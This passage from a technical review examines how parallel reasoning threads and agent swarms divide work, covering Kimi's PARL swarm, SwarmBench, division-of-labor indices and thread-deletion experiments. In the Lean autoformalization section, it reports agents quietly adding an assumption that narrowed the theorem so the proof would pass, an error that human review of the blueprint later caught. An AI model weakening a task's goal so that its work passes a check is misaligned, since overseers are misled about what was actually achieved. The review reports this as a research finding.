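Most of the BrowseComp gain disappears when the single agent has a simple way to manage its context. In the first row, a run counted as a failure if it outgrew the context window. In the second, the agent discarded its history when the window filled up, and this alone recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The swarm avoids the same problem by keeping each subagent's history out of the orchestrator's window, as APR did on Countdown. *Kimi K2.5* also describes the swarm as a form of context management.

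The remaining 3.5 points come from a single run of the benchmark, and the two methods had different step limits. The orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so ten subagents would have had up to 1,000 steps in total. Moonshot compares the two methods by critical steps, which do not measure the total amount of work.

The speed results are better evidence that the subagents divided the work. On WideSearch, the swarm reached an item F1 of 30% about three times as fast as the single agent, and 70% about 4.5 times as fast. If ten subagents all collected the same rows, the table would fill no sooner than with one. The speedup therefore suggests that the subagents collected different rows.

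This inference is limited because the single agent may also have slowed down as its context grew, which would inflate the speedup. The speedup is also compatible with duplicated work, since nine equally fast subagents would still be 4.5 times as fast as one agent if half of their combined work were repeats. Moonshot doesn't report how many subagents these runs used.

The comparison also measures the benefit of having a swarm, so training the orchestrator may account for only part of the difference. A fair test of PARL would give the same tools and subagents to K2.5 as it was before PARL training, much like the ten-thread control for APR.

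### What Moonshot left out, and what changed later

Moonshot does not publish the formulas for the parallelism and finish terms, their two weights or the schedule for reducing those weights. It reports no runs with either term removed, so its account of how each term prevents a failure has not been publicly tested. It gives no measure of overlap between subagents. Zhang treats Moonshot's swarm-size figures as claims about deployment that nobody has reproduced. Moonshot released the finished model's parameters, so outsiders could measure the overlap in its current behavior. To find out what PARL changed, they would also need the checkpoint from just before it.

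Later releases mainly raised the limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, which announced the first version, gave a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and *Kimi K2.6* raised these to 300 and 4,000. Moonshot did not disclose how K2.6's training differed. An undated help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, lists a K3 Swarm model with the same limits as K2.6 and gives PARL as the training method. The page also reports a 3 to 4.5 times reduction in critical steps, while the technical report gives the same figures for running time. The two measures can differ because some steps take much longer than others.

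Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* demonstrates several ways of dividing work. In one demonstration, each subagent wrote one chapter of a 100-page literature review, which is a clear split into parts. In another, subagents acting as a product manager, an investor and a customer-success specialist reviewed the same launch strategy. These roles are nominally different, but all three reviewers could raise the same objection. In a third, 20 subagents each rewrote the same novel in a different literary style. The user wanted all 20 versions, so each was a necessary part of the result, but they would have been alternatives if the user had wanted only the best one.

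### SwarmBench: many subagents, modest results

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) is an independent test of ten models as orchestrators. It has eight tasks with 50 examples each. The orchestrator cannot use tools or answer by itself, and the software hides part of the task from it, so it has to delegate. It chooses its subagents from a shared pool of smaller models. The table shows scores on four of the tasks and the average of all eight. The last row gives the best score of any pool model working alone.

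| Orchestrator | Mathematics | Batch download | Root-cause analysis | Wide search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Best single agent | 31.6 | 45.7 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 24.4 |

K2.5 came ninth of the ten on average. It ranked second, behind GPT-5.4, at diagnosing software failures from logs and other records. But it did poorly on wide search and batch downloads, even though its PARL training included both kinds of task. On downloads, GPT-5-mini working alone scored higher than K2.5 with a team.

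One possible reason is that PARL taught the orchestrator to work with particular subagents. Its subagents were Moonshot's own checkpoints during training, but other companies' models in SwarmBench. Gao and colleagues found that knowing the subagents matters. They gave GPT-5.4 written notes from earlier runs, including a card on each pool model's strengths and weaknesses, and its scores rose on all four tasks. Removing the cards lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points, more than removing either of the other two kinds of note. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, though, so they may also contain hints about its tasks.

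K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but it did not save the most time. The measure of time saved is the time the subagents would have needed one after another, divided by the time they actually took. Two subagents that each spend ten minutes on the same search in parallel count as a twofold gain, because the two searches would have taken 20 minutes in sequence. The measure therefore counts duplicate work in full, as ThreadWeaver's bonus does. Gao and colleagues say that good orchestrators must avoid repeated execution, but they don't report how often it happened.

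Running subagents at the same time also seems to matter less for accuracy than delegating at all. Gao and colleagues compared their swarm with AOrchestra, a system that creates subagents but runs them one after another. With GPT-5.4 as the main agent in both, the swarm scored 38.7 on wide search and AOrchestra scored 38.6. The swarm did better on long texts and on questions about many documents, but timing isn't the only difference between the two systems.

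A language model also scored how well each orchestrator split tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Scores for combining results were the lowest overall. Scores for splitting were lowest on mathematics, yet every orchestrator's team got at least 44% on it, compared with 31.6% for the best single agent. The gain may have come from repeated attempts, or from reasoning that a stronger orchestrator wrote into its assignments, rather than from dividing the work well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgments can be biased, but the low splitting scores fit the earlier traces, in which threads on mathematics problems often repeated each other.

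### What files and searches can reveal

Dividing work by file makes the division easier to check, as a trace printed by Moonshot shows. In the trace, a user asks for a web page about a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 videos totaling 24 hours. The orchestrator starts 32 subagents, and each fork message names one video and one output file, such as "analysis_01.json" for the first. A short program could confirm that the 32 assignments name different videos, that each subagent opened only its own video, and that all 32 output files exist. If the final page lacked an event from the seventh video, a reader would know which subagent to examine.

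The trace is weaker evidence that the model learned this division. The model's reasoning cites an instruction in a project file to have subagents handle large videos in parallel. That instruction and the existing files determined most of the split.

Later in the same trace, the orchestrator starts nine more subagents to cut short clips from the videos. The printed assignment contains the complete command for cutting a clip, so the subagent only has to run it. The orchestrator could have run the nine commands itself. The page uses the output of all nine subtasks, and each would count as a success in a finish rate, but delegating them adds little.

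Searches are harder to check than files, because subagents with different assignments can still open the same pages. Suppose three subagents must find the population, area and national income of 20 countries, and each country has one web page with all three figures. If they divide the countries, they open 7, 7 and 6 pages, for a total of 20. If each subagent instead finds one figure for all 20 countries, they open every page three times, for a total of 60. The fork messages describe separate jobs in both cases, even though the subagents repeat each other's reading in the second.

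In this case, the limit on critical steps favors the better division, since its longest branch has 7 steps and the other has 20. But the limit can fail to prevent smaller overlaps. If every subagent begins with the same two background searches, the critical steps rise by two whether there are three subagents or 100. The orchestrator may also fail to detect the repetition, because it receives only a final message from each subagent.

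The log of page visits would show both kinds of repetition. If one subagent opened 40 different pages and another opened 30, with 10 in common, then 10 of the 60 distinct pages were visited by both. Page visits can be compared more reliably than the words in two reasoning traces, since the same address normally leads to the same page. But the count still needs interpretation, because two subagents may need different facts from the same page or find the same fact on different pages.

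File access logs can also show whether subagents worked independently. Subagents that save to a shared folder may be able to read each other's results, so researchers should check that they were isolated before treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

### A division by files without PARL

A project in mathematical physics shows that agents can divide work by files without a method like PARL. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of language-model agents write a long proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Matrix-product states are a way of describing chains of quantum particles, and the theorem determines when two such descriptions give the same states. The agents ran on commercially available models and had different roles, tools and prompts. An orchestrator assigned their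 tasks and combined the results.

When the proof outgrew one agent's context, the agents themselves split it into smaller files and limited tasks, while a shared outline, the *blueprint*, recorded how the parts depended on one another. The core of the finished proof has 233 files and about 62,000 lines. Given this example, a tidy division by files in K2.5 would be weak evidence for the effect of PARL. The example doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the models were already capable before the project and their earlier training may have included work with files.

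Lean also provides an unusually direct test of whether the agents split the work into parts. Removing a file breaks the main theorem's proof only if the proof depends on a result in that file. Web searches leave no comparable record of which pages the final answer relied on. The test doesn't rule out duplication, though, because two agents can prove the same fact under different names and Lean will accept both.

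Lean also cannot check that an agent proved what the project needed. In an early round, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct for the narrower statement, and many later results came to rely on it. Lu and colleagues found such errors by reading the blueprint, which they reviewed six times. After they specified the intended statement, the agents had to reorganize many earlier arguments.

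## Measuring specialization and overlap

Most reasoning threads open no files and visit no web pages, so their text is the only record of how they divided the work. Biologists and roboticists have ways to measure how colonies and teams divide work. Most of these measures need only recorded behavior, so they would work on existing traces, but nobody appears to have published results for forked reasoning threads.

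### An index from insect colonies

Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*, proposed an index of division of labor for animal groups. The index is calculated from how each individual divides its effort among the group's tasks. For example, *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* uses the share of time that each bee spends on each task. For threads, the natural equivalent is the share of tokens that each thread devotes to each task.

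The index measures how much easier it becomes to guess the task when one knows the individual. Let p(i, t) be the share of all tokens that thread i spends on task t, with p(i) the thread's total share and p(t) the task's total share. Then

$$I=\sum_{i,t}p(i,t)\log_2\frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)},\qquad D=\frac{I}{H(T)},\qquad H(T)=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Here I is the mutual information between threads and tasks, and H(T) is the uncertainty about which task a randomly chosen token belongs to.

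Suppose two threads of equal length work on two tasks. One uses 90% of its tokens on the first task and 10% on the second, and the other does the reverse. A random token is equally likely to belong to either task, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing which thread the token came from reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the index is about 0.53. If both threads split their tokens evenly, knowing the thread doesn't help and the index is 0. If both do only the first task, there is no uncertainty to reduce and the index is undefined (0/0).

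This undefined case is a form of redundant sampling, so dropping such blocks from an average would hide the clearest duplicates. Researchers should report how many such blocks there are.

Dividing I by the uncertainty about the thread gives an index in the other direction, for how well the task predicts the thread. The two indices can differ a great deal. If four threads of equal length work on two tasks, two threads on each, the thread predicts the task perfectly (1), but the task only narrows the thread down to two candidates (0.5). *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports both indices and an overall value for wasps that collect three kinds of load. As its title indicates, high specialization is not necessarily a benefit.

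### One problem or many

Each thread ends at the join and the next problem starts new ones, whereas an insect remains the same individual all season. Researchers could compute the index separately for each block or pool threads with the same number across blocks. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* similarly pools fish into five size classes.

The index can be high when computed for each block but close to 0 when pooled over many problems. Suppose two threads each pick algebra or geometry by tossing a coin and then use only that method. In half of the blocks they pick different methods, and the index is 1. In the other half they pick the same method, and the index is undefined. When the blocks are pooled, each thread number uses both methods equally often, so the index is close to 0. A parent that always assigns one thread to each method, but in random order, scores 1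 on every block and close to 0 when pooled. Only fixed roles, as with the forking tokens of Jia and colleagues, could give a high score both ways.

*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines division of labor as consistency within individuals combined with differences between them, and notes that one number cannot easily capture both. It uses a simpler measure that also appears in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*:

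$$D'=\frac{\bar q}{p_1^2+p_2^2}-1$$

Here q̄ is how often individuals repeat their previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the group's overall shares of the two tasks. Random task choice gives 0, and complete specialization gives 1 if the tasks are equally common. The correction for chance is useful, but the measure would mislead on reasoning traces. If two threads each write ten steps of algebra and then ten of arithmetic, each stays on the same task in 18 of its 19 transitions. They score about 0.89 even though they did not divide the work, whereas the index from insect colonies gives 0.

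### The index depends on the list of tasks

Gorelick and Bertram (2007) reviewed fourteen indices and favored those that use a full table of individuals and tasks. Building such a table requires writing a list of tasks before counting.

The opaque partition of x² + y² = 25, with four solutions per thread, shows how the index depends on the definition of the tasks. Suppose an observer defines the tasks by the sign of x. The first thread has two solutions with x positive and two with x negative. The second might have two positive, one negative and one with x = 0, and the third one positive, two negative and one zero. If every solution takes the same number of tokens, the index is about 0.1 in both directions, close to the score for no division of labor. If each of the twelve solutions is instead its own task, the task fully determines the thread, and the index in that direction is 1.

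In Countdown, a program could use the search states as the tasks, but free-form mathematics has no ready-made tasks. A task list drawn from the fork messages would favor divisions that are easy to describe, so a low score could occur either because the threads didn't divide the work or because the list didn't capture how they divided it.

### Distances between threads

*Social entropy*, which Balch developed for teams of robots, can be calculated without naming the tasks. It is the entropy of the group sizes when members that behave alike are grouped together. Four threads that behave alike score 0 bits, two matching pairs that differ from each other score 1 bit, and four different threads score 2 bits. The result depends on how similar two members must be to count as alike, so Balch also proposed a version that adds up the entropy over all similarity thresholds.

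In *System Neural Diversity* (2023), Bettini and colleagues measure the behavioral distance d between every pair of agents and combine these distances into one number, their average:

$$\text{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

The average distance between threads doesn't show whether some of them are duplicates. Two pairs of identical threads, with a distance of 1 between the pairs, have an average distance of 0.67. Four threads that are all 0.67 apart have the same average, but none are duplicates. Social entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second.

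The distance compares agents' policies, meaning what each agent would tend to do in the same situation. For threads, researchers could take a recorded passage, place it after each thread's fork message or tag, and compare the model's next-token probabilities. This requires access to the model but no new reasoning traces. Two isolated threads with identical contexts would have a distance of exactly 0, even if their sampled texts differ. The measure can therefore distinguish a consistent difference from random variation in sampling, which comparing two finished texts cannot do.

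It would suit forking tokens and could detect an opaque partition without a description of it. But it cannot separate differences in method from differences in style. If one thread continues with "so" 70% of the time and "hence" 30%, and another does the reverse, their probabilities differ by 40 points on each word, even if the mathematics that follows is identical.

### Redundancy and synergy

Threads can behave differently without contributing different things to the answer. A method called *partial information decomposition* addresses this by asking what each source contributes to predicting a target. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe three kinds of information. Unique information comes from one source only, redundant information is available from each of several sources, and synergistic information is available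 only from sources taken together. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

Suppose two threads must determine whether a total is even, and each counts half of the cases. If each half-count is equally likely to be even or odd, one count alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it, so they provide one bit of synergy. If both threads count all the cases, the same bit is redundant. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can provide only redundant information.

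The calculation is difficult because two sources give only three equations for four unknowns, and researchers disagree about how to define the fourth. A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If one thread counts the solutions with positive x, the other counts those with negative x, and the target is the pair of counts, this rule can treat much of their information as redundant even though the threads share none. Riedl and Rosas describe the rule as an upper bound on redundancy outside the special case for which it is standard.

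The number of terms also grows so fast that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables, and APR can use ten threads on one puzzle. Researchers can analyze pairs or triplets instead, but may miss information that only a larger group provides. If three threads each count a third of the cases in the example above, no pair of counts predicts whether the total is even.

### A guessing game with ten agents

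*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the decomposition to groups of language-model agents. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a whole number, and the sum must match a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

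Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl measured synergy as how well two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses, beyond what either guess provided alone. Synergy was higher than in shuffled data under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (0.24, p = 0.014). This is consistent with agents needing a shared aim as well as different roles.

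The evidence is weaker than the pooled significance tests suggest. In a second test, based on each group's total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance from a well-calibrated test. Success rates also did not differ significantly among the three prompts.

The synergy score can also be positive when agents don't interact. Suppose two agents start with unrelated guesses, each equally likely to be high or low, and keep repeating them without interacting. Each guess gives one bit about the pair's next guesses, and together they give two. Both redundancy formulas that Riedl uses count one bit as redundant and the other as synergistic. Riedl therefore compares the scores with those from shuffled data, including versions that shift agents' histories in time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the links between agents.

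Riedl also used a statistical model to test whether agents differed consistently in their guesses after allowing for round-to-round changes across the whole group. Consistent differences were more common with personas, and more common still with the added instruction. The same test could be applied quite directly to threads, for example to check whether a thread's number predicts its length after allowing for differences between problems.

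The decomposition is harder to transfer because Riedl's agents persist over many rounds, while a forked thread usually returns one result. Researchers would have to pool many problems, perhaps recording only whether each thread and the final answer were right. They could not tell from those records whether the threads solved parts of a problem or tried alternative solutions. Suppose two threads each succeed half the time, independently. If they solve parts, both must succeed for the final answer to be right. If they try alternatives, one success is enough, provided the parent always picks a correct result when there is one. The smaller-of-two rule gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy in both cases, because swapping "right" and "wrong" turns one case into the other.

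A more helpful measure would be how often the final answer is right in blocks where exactly one thread's result is right. The answer should often be right if the threads tried alternatives and rarely if they worked on parts of the problem. The parent may repair a failed part by itself, though, so this count is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes a thread.

### How alike are independent samples?

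Any measure of overlap needs a baseline, because two solutions by the same model to the same question will resemble each other even if they were generated independently. Some similarity between threads therefore doesn't mean that training went wrong.

In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often two reasoning traces for the same problem reach the same final answer. Each of four reasoning models generated 16 independent traces per problem on over 100 problems from mathematics and science benchmarks, giving 120 pairs per problem and about 12,000 pairs per model. On average, over 80% of the pairs reached the same answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air, 94.5% did.

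Tu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the computation goes to equivalent reasoning paths, but their figure measures agreement on answers. Traces from an accurate model agree because they are correct. If a model solves each problem with 90% probability, at least 81% of independent pairs of traces will agree, whether or not they use the same method. Some of the agreeing traces are also useful, since a majority vote depends on them.

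In the newer tests, Lee and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues compared approaches and solutions directly and found little variety, even among separate correct answers from one model. Independent samples can therefore be highly redundant before anyone trains a model to fork.

The overlap between trained threads should be compared with the overlap between independent samples, not with zero. Qian and colleagues rated about 62% of Parallel-R1's path pairs as near-duplicates, but did not report the rate for independent samples. If that rate were 80%, forking would have made the paths more varied. If it were only 30%, the paths would be more alike than separate attempts, perhaps because they share everything the parent wrote before the fork.

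The two sets of pairs must match in question, model, temperature and approximate length. GRPO records conveniently contain several rollouts for every question. Researchers can compare threads from the same block with threads from different rollouts, and also check whether threads with the same number resemble each other. The table shows what to expect if there are two possible methods, assuming a similarity of 0.8 between threads that use the same method and 0.4 between threads that don't. The numbers are invented.

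| How the threads choose methods | Two threads in one block | Same thread number, different rollouts | Different thread numbers, different rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always use the same method | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Each chooses at random | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One takes each method, in random order | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Each thread number has its own method | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Threads that coordinate are less similar within a block than across rollouts, as in the third row. If threads have fixed roles, those with the same number are highly similar. Even a perfect division of labor scores 0.4 here rather than zero, because all the threads discuss the same question. Differences in the parents' routes before the fork would complicate the comparison across rollouts, so continuations from one shared fork point would be a better baseline where researchers can generate them.

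*OPE* includes a comparison that needs this kind of reference. Over 4,780 runs, four outline-guided paths produced a right answer in 402 cases where four independent paths did not, and the reverse happened in 232 cases. In 72% of those 232 cases, only one independent path was right, which the paper attributes mostly to luck in sampling. But only one outline-guided path was right in 60% of the 402 cases. With two sets of independent paths, one set would also sometimes succeed where the other failed. The test repeated each AIME question 32 times, so its records could be used to measure how often this happens.

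### How far to trust a model as judge

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two traces use the same method, so researchers usually ask a language model whether the traces reason alike. The model's errors can be large enough to change the result.

Tu and colleagues tested judges on a related task, predicting from the first 700 tokens of two traces whether they would reach the same answer. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-answer pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-answer pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Similarity between sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) scored 0.58. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model without special training, scored either 0.66 or 0.68; the paper gives both figures. The best version trained for the task averaged 0.87 in the detailed results, but the abstract gives 0.7072 for a trained judge.

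Plain accuracy would have been misleading here, because a judge that always answers "same" is right on about 80% of such pairs. Mistakes could also eliminate right answers when Tu and colleagues used the trained judge to discard duplicates. They grouped traces from Qwen3-32B on AIME25 and kept one from each group. With a strict threshold for calling traces equivalent, at least one right answer survived on 96.7% of the 30 problems. With a looser threshold, this fell to 70%, or eight fewer problems.

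Predicting an answer from an unfinished trace is a different task from recognizing a method in a finished one. On the second task, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, but they tested only 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 91%.

Even 85% accuracy distorts a measured rate. If the judge errs equally often in both directions and a share r of the pairs really use the same method, the share that it labels as the same is

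$$0.85\,r+0.15\,(1-r)=0.15+0.70\,r$$

A judge like this would report 15% duplicates when there were none, and would measure a real drop from 60% to 40% as a drop from 57% to 43%. Using the same judge for trained threads and independent samples cancels the constant 15 points, but the measured difference between them is still too small. The judge's errors may also differ between the two sets, for instance if threads carry labels such as "algebraic" and "geometric" that make one method look like two.

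GPT-5-mini's error rate on pairs of threads is still unknown, and measuring it would take a few hundred pairs with known answers. Some pairs could be a thread and a paraphrase of it, and others could be threads that human readers had independently labeled as using different methods. Running GPT-5-mini on both kinds, with any labels removed and the order of each pair reversed half the time, would show how often it misses duplicates and how often it mistakes different methods for duplicates.

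## Experiments that remove, copy or swap threads

Similarity scores measure how alike two threads' texts are, but not whether the answer depended on both. To find out, an auditor has to remove a thread, run one thread's job twice or swap the threads' instructions, and then let the run finish. This is fairly easy when threads only write text, because the log contains everything the parent reads at the join. The auditor can restart the run from the join with one thread changed, repeat this over many problems and compare accuracy. None of the systems described so far comes with a full set of such tests.

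### Five tests in order

The auditor first compares the forked model with independent sampling at the same total compute. If a forked run generates 2,400 tokens and a serial trace generates 800, the fair comparison is with three serial traces. *ParaThinker* states budgets as P × L, meaning P paths of at most L tokens each. Two methods with the same limit can generate very different numbers of tokens, so it is safer to compare actual token counts. The same parent should also combine the independent traces, because otherwise a better way of combining results could look like a better division of work.

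A forked model that is less accurate in this comparison may still be faster, but its division of work does not improve accuracy. Even if the model is more accurate, the cause may be something else, such as the extra context space in APR, where a control with a fixed number of threads accounted for nearly all of the gain from training.

Next, the auditor deletes one thread just before the join. It is worth running this test both with and without the thread's outline entry, because an empty entry may prompt the parent to do the missing work, while removing the entry hides the gap. The parent's token count also matters. *Second Thought* reports a deletion test on a programming agent whose parallel branches have fixed jobs. Without the branch that prepares possible next steps, the agent still solved 52.0% of tasks, but its main thread wrote 22,400 tokens instead of 20,300. According to the paper,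 the branch mainly saves the main thread from doing that planning itself.

Deleting a thread removes its job but also leaves the parent with one fewer attempt. To separate these effects, the auditor replaces the thread with a fresh sample of its sibling, running the sibling's fork message again and putting the new text and message in the first thread's place. This removes only the first thread's job and keeps the number of threads the same. As a control, the auditor should also rerun each thread from its own fork message, which should leave accuracy unchanged apart from noise.

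The fourth test swaps the fork messages before the threads start. Suppose thread 1 counts solutions with positive x in 95 of 100 runs without the swap. If it counts those with negative x in 93 of 100 runs after the swap, the message determines the job. If it still counts the positive ones, the job depends on the thread's number or position, and the message it received describes the other thread's work. This test works for ThreadWeaver, whose threads receive a number as well as a task. An APR or AsyncThink worker receives almost nothing but its message, so swapping two messages only renames the workers. For these systems, the auditor should edit the message instead, for example by changing "positive" to "negative".

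Finally, a reader who has not seen the run gets the fork messages and the thread texts in shuffled order and tries to match them. With three threads, a reader who guesses will match one text correctly on average, and will match all three one time in six. The auditor must first remove thread numbers and any sentence in which a thread restates its task. Otherwise the reader could match a thread by the task it announces rather than the work it does, and these can differ. One path in *OPE* announced divisor pairs and then tested exponents. A correct match also doesn't prove that a thread kept to its task. In the trailing-zeros example from Lian and colleagues, both threads reportedly did both jobs, but a reader might still match them by which job each text emphasizes. The reader should therefore mark any work that falls outside the matched message.

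### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model forks two threads, A and B, and solves 80% of problems. Accuracy falls to about 60% when the auditor deletes either thread. Both threads evidently help, but two different arrangements could produce this result.

In the first case, A and B do the same job and make independent errors. Each is right 60% of the time, and the parent usually picks the right answer when only one thread has it. Replacing A with a second run of B's job gives 79% accuracy, because any second attempt is as good as A. The fork helps by adding another attempt, and A's separate assignment has no measurable benefit.

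In the second, replacing A with a second run of B's job gives 61%. Another attempt at B's job is almost worthless, so A must have been doing something that B's job does not cover. This is a division of labor. Adding two possible results of deletion gives four patterns:

| Both threads | One deleted | One replaced by the other's job | Both deleted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 45% | Same job, independent errors |
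| 80% | 60% | 61% | 45% | Different jobs |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 45% | Same job, same errors |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Neither thread is needed |

Experiments should test the replacement in both directions, because the results can differ. If a second run of B's job can replace A, but a second run of A's job cannot replace B, then B's job probably includes A's. This could happen when B works on the whole problem and A works on one case of it.

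The second row doesn't show whether the threads solved different parts of the problem or tried alternative solutions. A parent that receives only one part may work out the other and still reach 60%. The auditor can limit the parent to a few dozen tokens after the join, which is enough to combine results but not to redo a thread's work. Deleting one thread should then make most answers wrong if the threads solved different parts, but leave many right if they tried alternatives.

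A small benchmark cannot distinguish these patterns reliably. With one run on each of 30 AIME problems, the gap between 79% and 61% has a standard error of about 12 points if the runs are independent. With 400 problems, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

### Two duplicates can each look useless

In the third row, deleting either A or B alone doesn't change accuracy, but deleting both lowers it by 35 points because each thread can substitute for the other. An auditor who tested one thread at a time would wrongly conclude that both were useless. This could happen often, since Qian and colleagues rated about 62% of path pairs as near-duplicates.

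Scoring each thread alone overstates the total contribution of threads that overlap. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) distinguishes the information that parallel paths provide together from the sum of what each provides alone, which counts any overlap repeatedly. For two identical threads, the sum is twice what they provide together, while deleting one thread at a time would understate their contribution by giving each a score of zero.

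Whether a thread helps or hurts can depend on which other threads are present. In the same deletion experiment from *Second Thought*, removing the branch that brings back earlier constraints lowered success from 52.0% to 48.0%. But an agent with only this branch solved 46.0% of tasks, compared with 48.7% with no branches. These differences are small and may partly reflect noise, but if they are real, the branch helps only in combination with others.

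Deleting groups of threads as well as single ones can reveal jobs that threads share. Testing every subset takes only four conditions for two threads, but 1,024 for the ten threads of an APR run. Testing all 45 pairs is feasible but would miss a job that three threads share. Starting with groups of threads that look alike would shorten the search.

### Counterfactual credit

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning face the same problem when several agents share one reward. A *difference reward* compares the shared reward R with what it would have been if agent i had taken a default action c_i and the others had acted as before:

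$$D_i=R(a_i,a_{-i})-R(c_i,a_{-i})$$

Here a_i is the agent's own action and a_{-i} is the other agents' actions. For threads, an action is a whole text. With an empty text as the default, thread A in the worked example earns 20 points. With a second run of B's job as the default, it earns 1 point in the first row and 19 in the second. The deletion and copying tests are difference rewards with different defaults, so they measure different things. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of default can be problematic.

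Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided choosing a default. Their method, COMA, compares an agent's action with the average over all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each:

$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid\tau_i)\,Q(s,(a_i',a_{-i}))$$

Q is a learned estimate of the return from state s, and π_i(a_i′ | τ_i) is the probability that the agent would choose a_i′ given its history τ_i. COMA trained units in the video game StarCraft, where each unit has a short list of actions. Comparing the Q of the chosen action with the average Q over the agent's possible actions shows whether the agent did better than usual, not whether the team needed it. A thread that always counts the negative solutions correctly has a COMA advantage of zero on every run, even if the answer would be wrong without that thread.

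A thread has too many possible texts to list, but a program can sample some. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message in a team of language-model agents with several alternatives from the same agent, and run the rest of the team to the end with each one. They prove that the credit this assigns to the message is unbiased if the record includes everything the later agents read. The guarantee extends to random components that the program can resample, but not to unrecorded changes in the outside world. The method would therefore suit text-only threads better than agents that search a changing web.

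They also prove that deleting an agent introduces an error that more runs do not reduce. If a thread normally never returns an empty message, the parent has never received one, so its accuracy after a deletion partly reflects the unfamiliar input. The copying test is less affected because the parent still receives an ordinary thread, although two threads with the same job may also be unusual.

*RREDCoT* (2026) offers related evidence from single reasoning traces. Scores from leaving out part of a trace correlated highly with gradient size, which measures how strongly the text affects the model's output. The paper's own method for assigning credit agreed most with resampling. Deletion and resampling are not interchangeable, because a passage can strongly affect the text that follows without improving the chance of a right answer.

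Resampling gives noisy results on any single problem. Chen and colleagues tested one team with parallel branches, in which a planner writes a plan, two solvers work separately and an integrator combines their results. They sampled four alternative plans, continued each one four times, and checked whether two halves of the continuations gave similar rankings of the plans. The rank correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.64 for a simple two-agent chain. An auditor can average over problems to judge a thread's usual role, but judging one thread in one run would require many more continuations.

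Counterfactual credit can also improve training. In a two-agent team with a 512-token limit per message, Chen and colleagues' method reached 82.8% on MATH500, while a method that gave both agents the same score reached 74.5%. With a 2,048-token limit, the new method and the shared-score method's best checkpoint were only half a point apart. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that credit from deletion often improved two-agent teams, but the gains varied by model and dataset. In both experiments, the agents worked one after the other.

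*Shapley values* deal with duplicates more fairly. They average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. For two threads, where v is the accuracy with a given set of threads,

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(AB)-v(B)\bigr]$$

For the duplicates in the third row of the table, this is half of 35 plus half of 0, or 17.5 points. For either kind of thread in the first two rows, it is half of 15 plus half of 20, which is also 17.5. The Shapley value divides the credit among the threads but doesn't show whether they did the same job. An auditor should therefore report accuracy for each set of threads along with the Shapley values.

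Zhang's survey mentions SHARP, which uses Shapley values to credit agents. Of the 84 works retained in the survey, Zhang found only one that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, the method of Chen and colleagues.

### Lazy agents

A jointly trained team can also drift toward having one agent do everything. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in ReMA, a training method for two agents that take turns. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents share model weights but receive different instructions, and both learn from one reward for the final answer.

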